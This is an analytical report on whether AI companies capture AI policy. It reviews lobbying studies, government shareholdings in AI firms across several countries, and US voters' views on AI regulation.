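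Lobbying could be widespread in AI policy and still appear in only 3% of articles, because private meetings rarely make the news. Outside public debate, the most common findings were of companies ignoring existing laws or stretching their meaning, on matters such as copyright and privacy. These cases are easy to report because they lead to lawsuits. But a company that breaks a law hasn't necessarily influenced the people who write or enforce it.

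Birhane and colleagues also noted the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to national interest and competitiveness. In eight articles, the competitiveness argument appeared alongside a government repeating the industry's case, which is labelled "government adopting industry framing". That label would apply whether lobbying had persuaded an official or the official already held the view.

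The team say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which goes further than a count of news reports can support. The list is more useful than the count because investigators can use it to decide what to look for. Ten of the instances, for example, involved senior people moving between government and industry. In four of those, two in the United States and two in Britain, the official still owned part of a company while in office.

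### Comments on federal AI policy

Researchers can use public documents to check a prediction of Wagner's theory of information capture, in which companies wear down an agency with more material than anyone else can supply or answer. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments submitted in response to 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, most of them from individuals, and near-copies from mass campaigns.

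They used an AI model to pull out every source a comment cited, tested it against documents that people had marked by hand, and sorted the commenters into six types. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. At equal length, other organisations cited much more:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
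| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

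Companies' comments were not full of technical studies, which they should have been if companies were overwhelming agencies with such studies. This counts against the idea that companies are capturing AI policy through written comments alone. So does the fact that only one of the 17 experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues raised information overload as a problem.

The comparison by Tran and colleagues is weaker evidence against Wagner than it first appears. Wagner was concerned about the volume of material, and a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also excluded the reports and articles that commenters attached, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put much of its material. A company can also supply its own test results without citing anything, and the agency may not be able to get that information elsewhere.

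The trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, and government sources more than twice as often. Companies may leave careful legal argument to these associations, in which case the industry's arguments as a whole are better sourced than the companies' own comments.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this affected policy. Many of the requests have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Company executives who can call the White House directly also have little need to cite sources in written comments.

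### Safety as an argument against rules, and for them

Voluntary safety work can become a reason not to regulate. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company might avoid privacy law by training a model on synthetic (software-generated) data and arguing that the data describe no real person. It might change future law by persuading officials that its own safety measures make binding rules unnecessary.

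Their main example of change is safety testing. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, and describe the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. When a legislature proposes binding requirements, the same companies may say the science of testing is too immature. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Together, the two claims lead to more research, some of it paid for by the companies, and more voluntary pledges.

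The argument can be correct even when it suits the company. If testing is immature, a law that locks in today's tests could do harm. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith. That is fair, but it makes their account hard to test, since good and bad safety work could both serve the same purpose.

The California case fits only partly. Anthropic came to favor SB 1047 after legislators amended it, and it endorsed SB 53, which requires safety plans that several large developers were already publishing voluntarily. Legislators could be seen as having turned voluntary practice into law or as having narrowed the law to match what developers already did. The September 2026 accord fits better because the government accepted voluntary steps and left legislation for later.

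Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues instead that powerful organisations could use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and that the field has enormous potential for this. He also reviews and criticises proposals for reducing the danger. Like Yew and Judge, he gives reasons to expect a kind of capture but does not measure it. The kind Yew and Judge describe is closer to what most of the experts feared in 2024. But no state had a frontier safety law then, and companies may find more uses for such rules once they exist.

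### How near these studies come to proof

The AI studies answer different questions, so their results can't simply be added together.

| Study | Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | What informed people see in private | Whether they are right about its effects |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | What kinds of influence journalists report | How common each kind really is |
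| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 public comments | What companies tell agencies on the record | What they say in private, and what agencies do |
| Yew and Judge | Company statements and laws | How a safety claim could weaken regulation | Whether it did |
| Metcalf | Argument | How a safety rule could serve incumbents | Whether any has |

Tran and colleagues ran the hardest test of the theory, because their data could have confirmed it but mostly did not. None of the five studies links a company's request to a decision and then examines what would have happened without the request.

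Research on lobbying in general comes closer to showing cause than research on AI policy does. Kalla and Broockman's experiment is the best evidence that donors get better access, because they randomly assigned the wording of meeting requests, but it did not test whether the meetings changed policy. Kang's study estimates the effect of lobbying on policy itself, but it relies on assumptions about how companies behave. Even Kang's study does not show capture, because a measure that energy companies lobbied for may also have been good for the country.

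A convincing study of lobbying on AI policy would probably combine records of what companies requested with a test of whether lobbying changed the outcome. Researchers could list the changes each company requested to a state bill in its letters and testimony, then trace them through successive drafts. They could check whether clauses that companies opposed disappeared more often than similar clauses that nobody opposed, or than the same clauses in states where the companies lobbied little. They could also check whether a company's success rate fell after a legislator with close ties to its lobbyists unexpectedly left office.

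SB 1047 is a good case for the first part. Anthropic requested changes in a public letter, and the legislature adopted many of them, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the five AI studies. It doesn't prove capture, since the bill's sponsor may have accepted the changes because they improved the bill, or because he needed votes that had nothing to do with Anthropic. State legislatures have considered hundreds of AI bills since, so researchers should have enough cases to test some of these explanations against each other.

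Federal decisions are harder to study in this way. Lobbying reports list the subject but not the request, and presidents don't have to publish drafts of executive orders or say who commented on them. Some requests are public, such as OpenAI's in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The funding condition in the Action Plan that July matched part of this request. But House Republicans had already voted for a much stronger ban on state AI regulation, so OpenAI was one of several asking for the same thing, and the public record doesn't show whose request influenced the plan.

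## What changes when governments themselves invest in AI?

A government that owns shares in AI companies, or counts on the data centres they promise to build, can lose money or jobs by regulating them strictly, even if no official personally owns shares. France opposed binding rules for advanced models while its state investment bank owned part of the country's leading developer. But China invests more than any European country and still makes companies pass a security review before they offer a chatbot to the public, so state investment doesn't reliably lead to lighter rules.

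### The federal stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the government would pay $20.47 a share with money already promised to the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the profits from it.

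The stake is passive. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its business making chips for other companies falls below 51%.

The U.S. government's Intel shares were worth $42 billion by July 2026, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). A 10% fall in Intel's share price would cost the government about $4.2 billion. Officials don't receive the gains, but they can take credit for them. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that Trump pointed to the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker".

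Safety rules for frontier models would affect Intel only indirectly, by reducing demand for computing power, so the government's stake in the company matters more as a precedent. Roytburg counted 30 such deals, worth $26.7 billion, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, put the number of companies at 40 by November. The administration has concentrated on industries it considers critical to national security, such as chips, minerals and nuclear energy. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes this as a break with the market-based policy the country had followed since the Second World War.

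Congress has little information about the government's shareholdings. Roytburg found no single list of them, and only one of the four agencies involved has clear statutory authority to own shares. When the government bought shares in banks in 2008, Congress gave the programme its own inspector general. Roytburg also reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had raised the price. She notes that nobody has alleged insider trading over these purchases.

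Owning part of the AI industry gives a government a new reason to favor weak rules if it looks mainly at its own budget. A hypothetical weak rule gains the industry $10 billion and costs everyone else $12 billion. If the government owns 10% of the industry, $1 billion of the gain goes to the Treasury instead of private shareholders, but the country is still $2 billion worse off. A government that counts everyone's gains and losses therefore has no new reason to choose the weak rule.

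### A quarter of chip sales to China

The US government also has a direct financial interest in its export controls, which are one kind of AI regulation. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China for a 25% cut. A think tank estimate cited by TechInformed puts the H200's performance at almost six times that of the chip Nvidia could sell to China before.

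The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its cut as a tax on imports. The chips travel from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States for a security review, and Nvidia pays the duty when they arrive. They then go on to China. TechSpot reports that the January 2026 tariff covers the H200 and a comparable AMD chip but exempts chips for American data centres. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes the tariff as largely a condition for sales that the government had previously banned.

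The administration argues that the arrangement protects national security and lets American companies back into a large market. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former Asia adviser, told Congress that selling these chips put the country on the "wrong track" and would hurt it in the AI race. If he is right, the government is taking money from sales that it should prohibit.

A 25% duty on Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China would raise little money by a government's standards. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, so a duty on all of them would raise $600 million. At that rate, it would raise $2.4 billion a year, or about 0.05% of federal revenue.

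That interest did not stop the administration from tightening its rules. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports new limits in mid-November, while officials were divided over selling Nvidia's chips abroad. The same week, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Officials who disagree this openly are probably not following a single financial motive.

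### Should Washington own part of OpenAI?

In 2026 the debate moved from chipmakers to AI developers. Sam Altman first suggested to the administration in early 2025 that the government take a stake in OpenAI. By July 2026 he was proposing that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American.

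A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Those payments would cost about $340 billion a year, so the fund would have to earn about 5% annually to cover them.

Trump said in June that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in AI companies through voluntary agreements. As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend", which CTV News describes as payments to Americans from taxes on the AI sector.

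Supporters of public ownership expect that AI will make its owners extremely rich and may put other people out of work. Shares would give the public part of the profits without Congress having to guess the right tax rate. Sanders also wants ownership to serve as a form of regulation, because the votes that come with the shares would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge objects that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", as WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) gives the example of officials deciding whether to hold back an OpenAI model when they would have a financial interest in releasing it. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favour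 with the administration. Fortune adds that most of these companies lose billions of dollars a year, so a stake might turn into a bailout.

David Sacks also opposed Sanders's plan, but Ma (2026) reports that he acknowledged its appeal, even to conservatives.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, fears too much of the wrong regulation. In a June 2026 analysis, it argues that companies could use the government's position on their boards to press for rules that shut out newcomers. A government with shares in every large developer would also have less reason to want them to compete. Rules that protect incumbents are an older kind of regulatory capture, and they would suit a shareholder government just as well as having no rules.

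The US government was restricting AI models while these talks went on. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, six days before news of the 5% proposal, and Anthropic had to disable two models for most of June because of export controls. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after officials gave it what Fortune calls a green light. A company facing such restrictions has an obvious reason to offer the government a share of its profits. It is unknown whether the offer would have changed any decision, because a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

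### France, Mistral and the AI Act

Three French researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. It is Europe's best-known attempt at a national champion in AI, meaning a domestic company that a government backs to avoid depending on foreign ones. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, invested in Mistral's first funding round that June and in later rounds. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

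Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, joined Mistral as a founding adviser. In September 2023 the government appointed him and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee advising it on generative AI. French media reported late that year that O had paid €176 for Mistral shares that were by then worth about €23 million on paper.

O campaigned publicly against strict EU rules. He helped organise an open letter from more than 150 European executives in June 2023, and he warned that autumn that the AI Act could kill Mistral. He said he was defending European start-ups, which would have fewer lawyers than Google or Microsoft to deal with the rules. France's ethics authority had limited his lobbying of former government colleagues for three years after he left office, and no official body has found that he broke those limits.

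In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put binding duties on developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing these duties. They wanted codes of conduct for the models, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate how people use AI because that is where the risks arise.

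The Act's final text went against them on the main point. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, though developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety testing, protecting the models against theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Mistral's models at the time were well below that threshold. Within days of the December 2023 agreement, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

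France's reasons are hard to separate. Bpifrance's stake was too small for its profits to matter much to the French state, so fear of depending on American technology better explains France's position. Germany had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy took the same position without a company of comparable standing. O's shares gave him a strong personal interest, but that isn't evidence that he changed the government's mind, since it already wanted a French competitor to OpenAI.

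The sovereignty argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. The member states had already approved the Act. Several members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral, which they had heard described as Europe's independent alternative, had been negotiating with a large American company.

### The digital omnibus

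The next fight was over when the Act would take effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing borrowers. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause.

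The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. But on 18 November France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The next day the Commission proposed delaying those rules as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws.

The Commission's main reason was practical. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their deadline, and several member states hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to cut the cost of compliance and make Europe more competitive.

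Its proposal would have started the clock once the standards were ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and agreed on these in May 2026:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date in the May 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
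| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The deal also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The companies therefore got a delay of 12 to 16 months on one set of rules and none on the other. Their lobbying may have helped. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate influence, calculated in 2025 that the technology industry spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions on all subjects. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. But the standards explaining how to comply were late, which made compliance difficult. The late standards explain the delay better than they explain the parts of the proposal that would have permanently reduced companies' duties, such as dropping the requirement to train staff to understand AI.

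The omnibus kept the rules on general-purpose models, which are the ones that bind Mistral. If state investment had driven the omnibus, those rules should have been the first to be cut. One reason they were kept is that EU law requires the agreement of the Parliament and most member states, and few member states have a leading developer to protect.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain has a much smaller public stake in AI companies and no equivalent of the AI Act. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the government repeated the aim in vaguer words in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. Ministers then delayed the bill several times. British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers worried about making the country less attractive to AI companies and diverging from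 the Trump administration.

The British government signed voluntary agreements on using AI in public services with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July. The OpenAI agreement also covered investment in data centres. During Trump's state visit in September, Microsoft promised to invest £22 billion in Britain and Google £5 billion. These pledges gave ministers something to lose, although they didn't make the government a shareholder. A company can cancel a planned data centre far more easily than it can close an existing one.

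The largest of these pledges came when the bill was already late, so they can't have caused the original delay, though the hope of attracting them could have. One argument against a purely national law is that most leading developers are American and may release their products later in a small market that regulates alone. Britain has instead relied on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent.

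Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept that order of priorities while sounding more alarmed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 report in Business Quarter, says Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British bill. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill.

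An international agreement would address the fear of losing investment to less strict countries, because they would all have the same rules. Seeking one also postpones any domestic drawbacks. Burnham's position is consistent with both serious concern about AI and reluctance to upset investors. It will be easier to tell the two apart if the G20 negotiations fail and he has to decide whether to legislate alone.

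### The United Arab Emirates

In Abu Dhabi, the people who invest in AI and those who regulate it are nearly the same. MGX, a state-backed fund that has done business with the Trump family's crypto company, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the national security adviser and a brother of the Emirati president. The government also builds its own AI models, called Falcon, through a research institute.

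The Emirates have no binding safety law for general-purpose models. A 2024 charter lists twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but sets no penalties. Some narrower rules are binding, such as a regulation in Dubai's financial free zone on how autonomous systems use personal data.

The United Arab Emirates looks like the clearest case of heavy state investment alongside light rules, but the investment may not be the reason for the light rules. The country tends to regulate new industries lightly to attract foreign business, whether or not the state owns part of them. Emirati safety rules would also barely affect the value of MGX's shares in OpenAI, which depends far more on US and EU decisions, so the state's financial interest gives it more reason to care about other countries' AI laws than about its own.

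The United States also imposes some of the rules on AI in the Emirates. The Emirates need American licences to import Nvidia's best chips, and those licences come with security and reporting conditions.

### China as a test

China's government invests heavily in AI, yet its rules are not among the lightest, which suggests that state investment doesn't reliably lead to light regulation. The government finances chipmakers and AI companies through national and local funds, including a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) state chip fund launched in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund launched in January 2025. State bodies also hold special 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which can come with a board seat.

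China nevertheless adopted binding rules for generative AI before the EU did. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. These companies are also responsible for what their models produce, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content.

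These rules deal mainly with information that the Communist Party considers dangerous, and much less with the accidents and loss of control that worry many Western researchers. A government that is strict about threats to its own power can still be relaxed about other risks. The government's interest in economic growth also influenced the details. The April 2023 draft required developers to guarantee that their training data were accurate, while the final version only called for effective measures to improve accuracy. The final version also exempted research and products that companies don't offer to the public in China. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that the authorities enforce AI rules leniently because they want the industry to succeed.

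The five cases don't line up by amount of state investment:

| Government | Its financial interest in AI | Binding rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Shares in Intel and others, and a quarter of some chip sales to China | No general federal rules, but state laws and occasional export controls |
| France | Shares in Mistral through Bpifrance | The EU's AI Act, after France opposed this part of it |
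| United Kingdom | Promised data centres and a small public fund | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Shares in three leading American developers, and its own models | None |
| China | Large state funds and special shares | Security assessment and registration before public release |

China, with some of the heaviest investment, reviews services before their release, while Britain, with perhaps the least, has no comparable law. Five countries are too few to rule out a weaker link between investment and light regulation, and the investments in the table are hard to compare because a share in Intel and a promised data centre give a government different reasons to avoid regulating. Officials in France and China did try to soften rules that might hold back domestic companies, but France could not dictate the result because it had to agree the rules with 26 other countries.

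State ownership may change how a government controls a company more than how strictly it does so. A government with special shares can give a company instructions without passing a law. According to Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, the Trump administration used its "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, to stop the company from halting production at an Illinois plant. Such control can be strict, but it is harder for outsiders to see than a published rule, and officials can apply it to one company and not to its rivals.

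An agreement with only some AI developers would allow a better test of whether government ownership affects regulation than any comparison between countries. If OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake and Anthropic gave it none, researchers could compare how long officials held back each company's models when the risks were similar.

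## What do voters of each party want, and how have they responded to deregulation?

Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, and few want less. Democrats and Republicans differ on how fast AI should develop, how much it matters to stay ahead of China and, most of all, how Trump has handled AI. Voters have had their clearest effect on data centres, which many towns and counties can block, but Congress has passed no general AI safety law.

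### Support for regulation in both parties

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research. Those who wanted more included 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans.

In December 2025, Navigator Research found 60% in favour, including 63% of Democrats, 52% of independents and 59% of Republicans. Most of the increase since then came from Democrats, and the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13. The two-point rise among Republicans could be due to chance.

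Pollsters with no progressive leanings have gotten similar results. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). In the same poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same about Congress. A third of Republicans said this about the administration, according to Yam News (2026).

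Rasmussen Reports, whose results tend to lean Republican, surveyed 1,074 likely voters in mid-September. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, found that 64% thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, while 26% wanted the government to stay out of the way and let the free market decide.

In an October survey of 2,980 adults by the University of Southern California (USC), 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of those who used AI every day (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found 65% saying "too little". The two surveys used different panels, so the difference only suggests that opinion moved.

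Democrats have not always supported AI regulation more than Republicans. In March 2026, a Vanderbilt University poll found slightly more support among Republicans, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 56% | – | 61% |
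| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Support stricter government regulation | 80% | – | 61% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| USC, October 2026 | Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 72% | 68% |

The Republican figures are close together, while the Democratic ones range over 30 points. Different question wording probably explains some of that range. Democrats may also have grown more critical during 2026 as they came to associate light regulation with Trump.

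"More regulation" can mean a safety test for frontier models, a limit on chatbots for children or a tax on companies that replace workers. Some pollsters have therefore asked about particular rules. In a May 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards, 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory security tests and 17% preferred voluntary ones, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

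Voters agree less about who should write the rules. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry, a third chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose the AI companies. A poll by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris polling firms found that 74% supported an agency, but MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) shows that the question was about a "bipartisan" agency. That word may have reassured people who don't trust whichever party is in power.

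### Where the parties differ

Trump's AI policy divides voters more sharply than regulation does. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 15 and 16 September, in which 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. Among Democrats, 4% approved and 86% disapproved, while among Republicans 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. The published results don't identify a sponsor.

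Many Republicans seem to have had no opinion of what Trump was doing about AI, which would explain why fewer of them approved of it than the 77% who approved of the job he was doing overall. The gap doesn't look like a revolt, because fewer of them disapproved of his AI policy (18%) than of his presidency (23%).

Republicans' own priorities differed from those they saw in Trump. 73% said they put safety first, and 18% said innovation. But 42% thought Trump put innovation first, and 28% thought he put safety first. Some of his supporters therefore approved of his policy despite disagreeing with its emphasis, and others believed he shared their concern.

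*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that a larger share, 67%, disapproved of Trump's performance on AI in a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC between 24 and 28 September. The figure is probably higher partly because the September online poll offered "not sure" as an answer, which 29% chose. The AP-NORC survey is the more reliable of the two because it drew its sample from a panel recruited at random.

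Republicans and Democrats agreed on two aims in an AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with countries such as China this highly, while Democrats were more likely to do so for limiting environmental harm. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

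Trump's voters also disagree with one another. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, asked whether it was more important to make AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or to develop it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement split evenly, with 42% choosing each option. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety.

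Only 13% of Trump voters in that poll wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. Not all of these voters necessarily oppose Trump's policy. Broad principles are close to what the six companies signed in September, so voters who chose that option may be quite content with the accord.

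### How wording produces agreement and division

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 91% of adults called it very or somewhat important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI. The term doesn't specify any rule or tradeoff, so people who worry about deepfakes and people who worry about human extinction can both support it.

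Quinnipiac next asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Support for AI regulation falls when pollsters mention that the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that danger, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead.

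Mentioning China doesn't by itself produce the split. In a December 2025 Fox News survey, eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach to managing AI's risks over rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Politico's respondents had to accept China pulling ahead in order to choose safety, a tradeoff that Fox's careful option did not include.

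| Poll | Cost attached to caution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% for independent standards |
| Fox News, December 2025 | None stated, though speed would help the US stay ahead of China | 80% for a careful approach |
| Politico, May 2026 | China develops AI faster | MAGA Trump voters 42% to 42%; other Trump voters 54% for safety |
| Politico, September 2026 | The US might fall behind | Respondents split |

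Most people would like safer AI, and many would give up some speed for it, but a large minority would not give up a national advantage. Trump frames almost every decision about AI as a race with China, the framing most favourable to his position. Supporters of regulation answer that the country can regulate AI without losing its lead, but the Politico questions didn't let respondents express that view.

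Voters' support for a policy depends as much on the alternatives offered as on its costs. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both accurately cite the survey.

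The institute's questions may have slightly raised support for regulation, because they illustrated mandatory standards with examples that hardly anyone would oppose, such as preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons. The institute also recruited its respondents from people who had signed up for online panels. Even so, the gaps between the parties were small, with 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supporting mandatory safety tests before a model's release.

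### State laws and officials' investments

Few polls include a direct question about preemption, although it has been the central fight over AI in Congress. The AI Policy Institute asked people which of three arrangements came closest to their views.

| Arrangement | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation | 50% | 54% | 48% | 47% |
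| States may set their own rules indefinitely | 20% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 11% | 20% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 19% | 13% |

The institute adds the first two rows and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That is right for now, because there is no federal statute for frontier AI. But the half who chose the first arrangement would accept preemption once Congress had acted, and the question set no minimum strictness for the federal law. Only one voter in five wanted states to keep their powers whatever Congress did.

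This helps explain an apparent contradiction with Politico's May poll, in which 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules and 24% wanted the states to. Harris voters answered similarly, 51% to 27%. People can prefer one national set of rules and still object to cancelling state laws before those rules exist. The Republican leadership has had difficulty because its proposals tried to stop the states before national rules were in place.

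Poll questions that name a politician are weaker evidence of what voters think about preemption. In December 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) told Democratic voters that the bill to stop states regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, and 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. Many of those voters would have opposed almost any bill described that way.

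These results don't show what voters think of officials' AI investments. The closest evidence is a 2023 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in which 86% of voters, including large majorities in both parties, wanted to ban members of Congress from trading individual shares. But people may dislike such trading without believing that it changes policy. Pollsters could test whether knowing about the investments affects voters' views by telling a random half of respondents about Trump's Nvidia shares, then asking all respondents what they think of his AI policy.

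### Voting on data centres

Opposition to data centres affected elections before opposition to deregulation did. In November 2025, anger over electricity prices helped Democrats win the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey, according to *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025). Both winners had promised to shield households from price rises caused by data centres.

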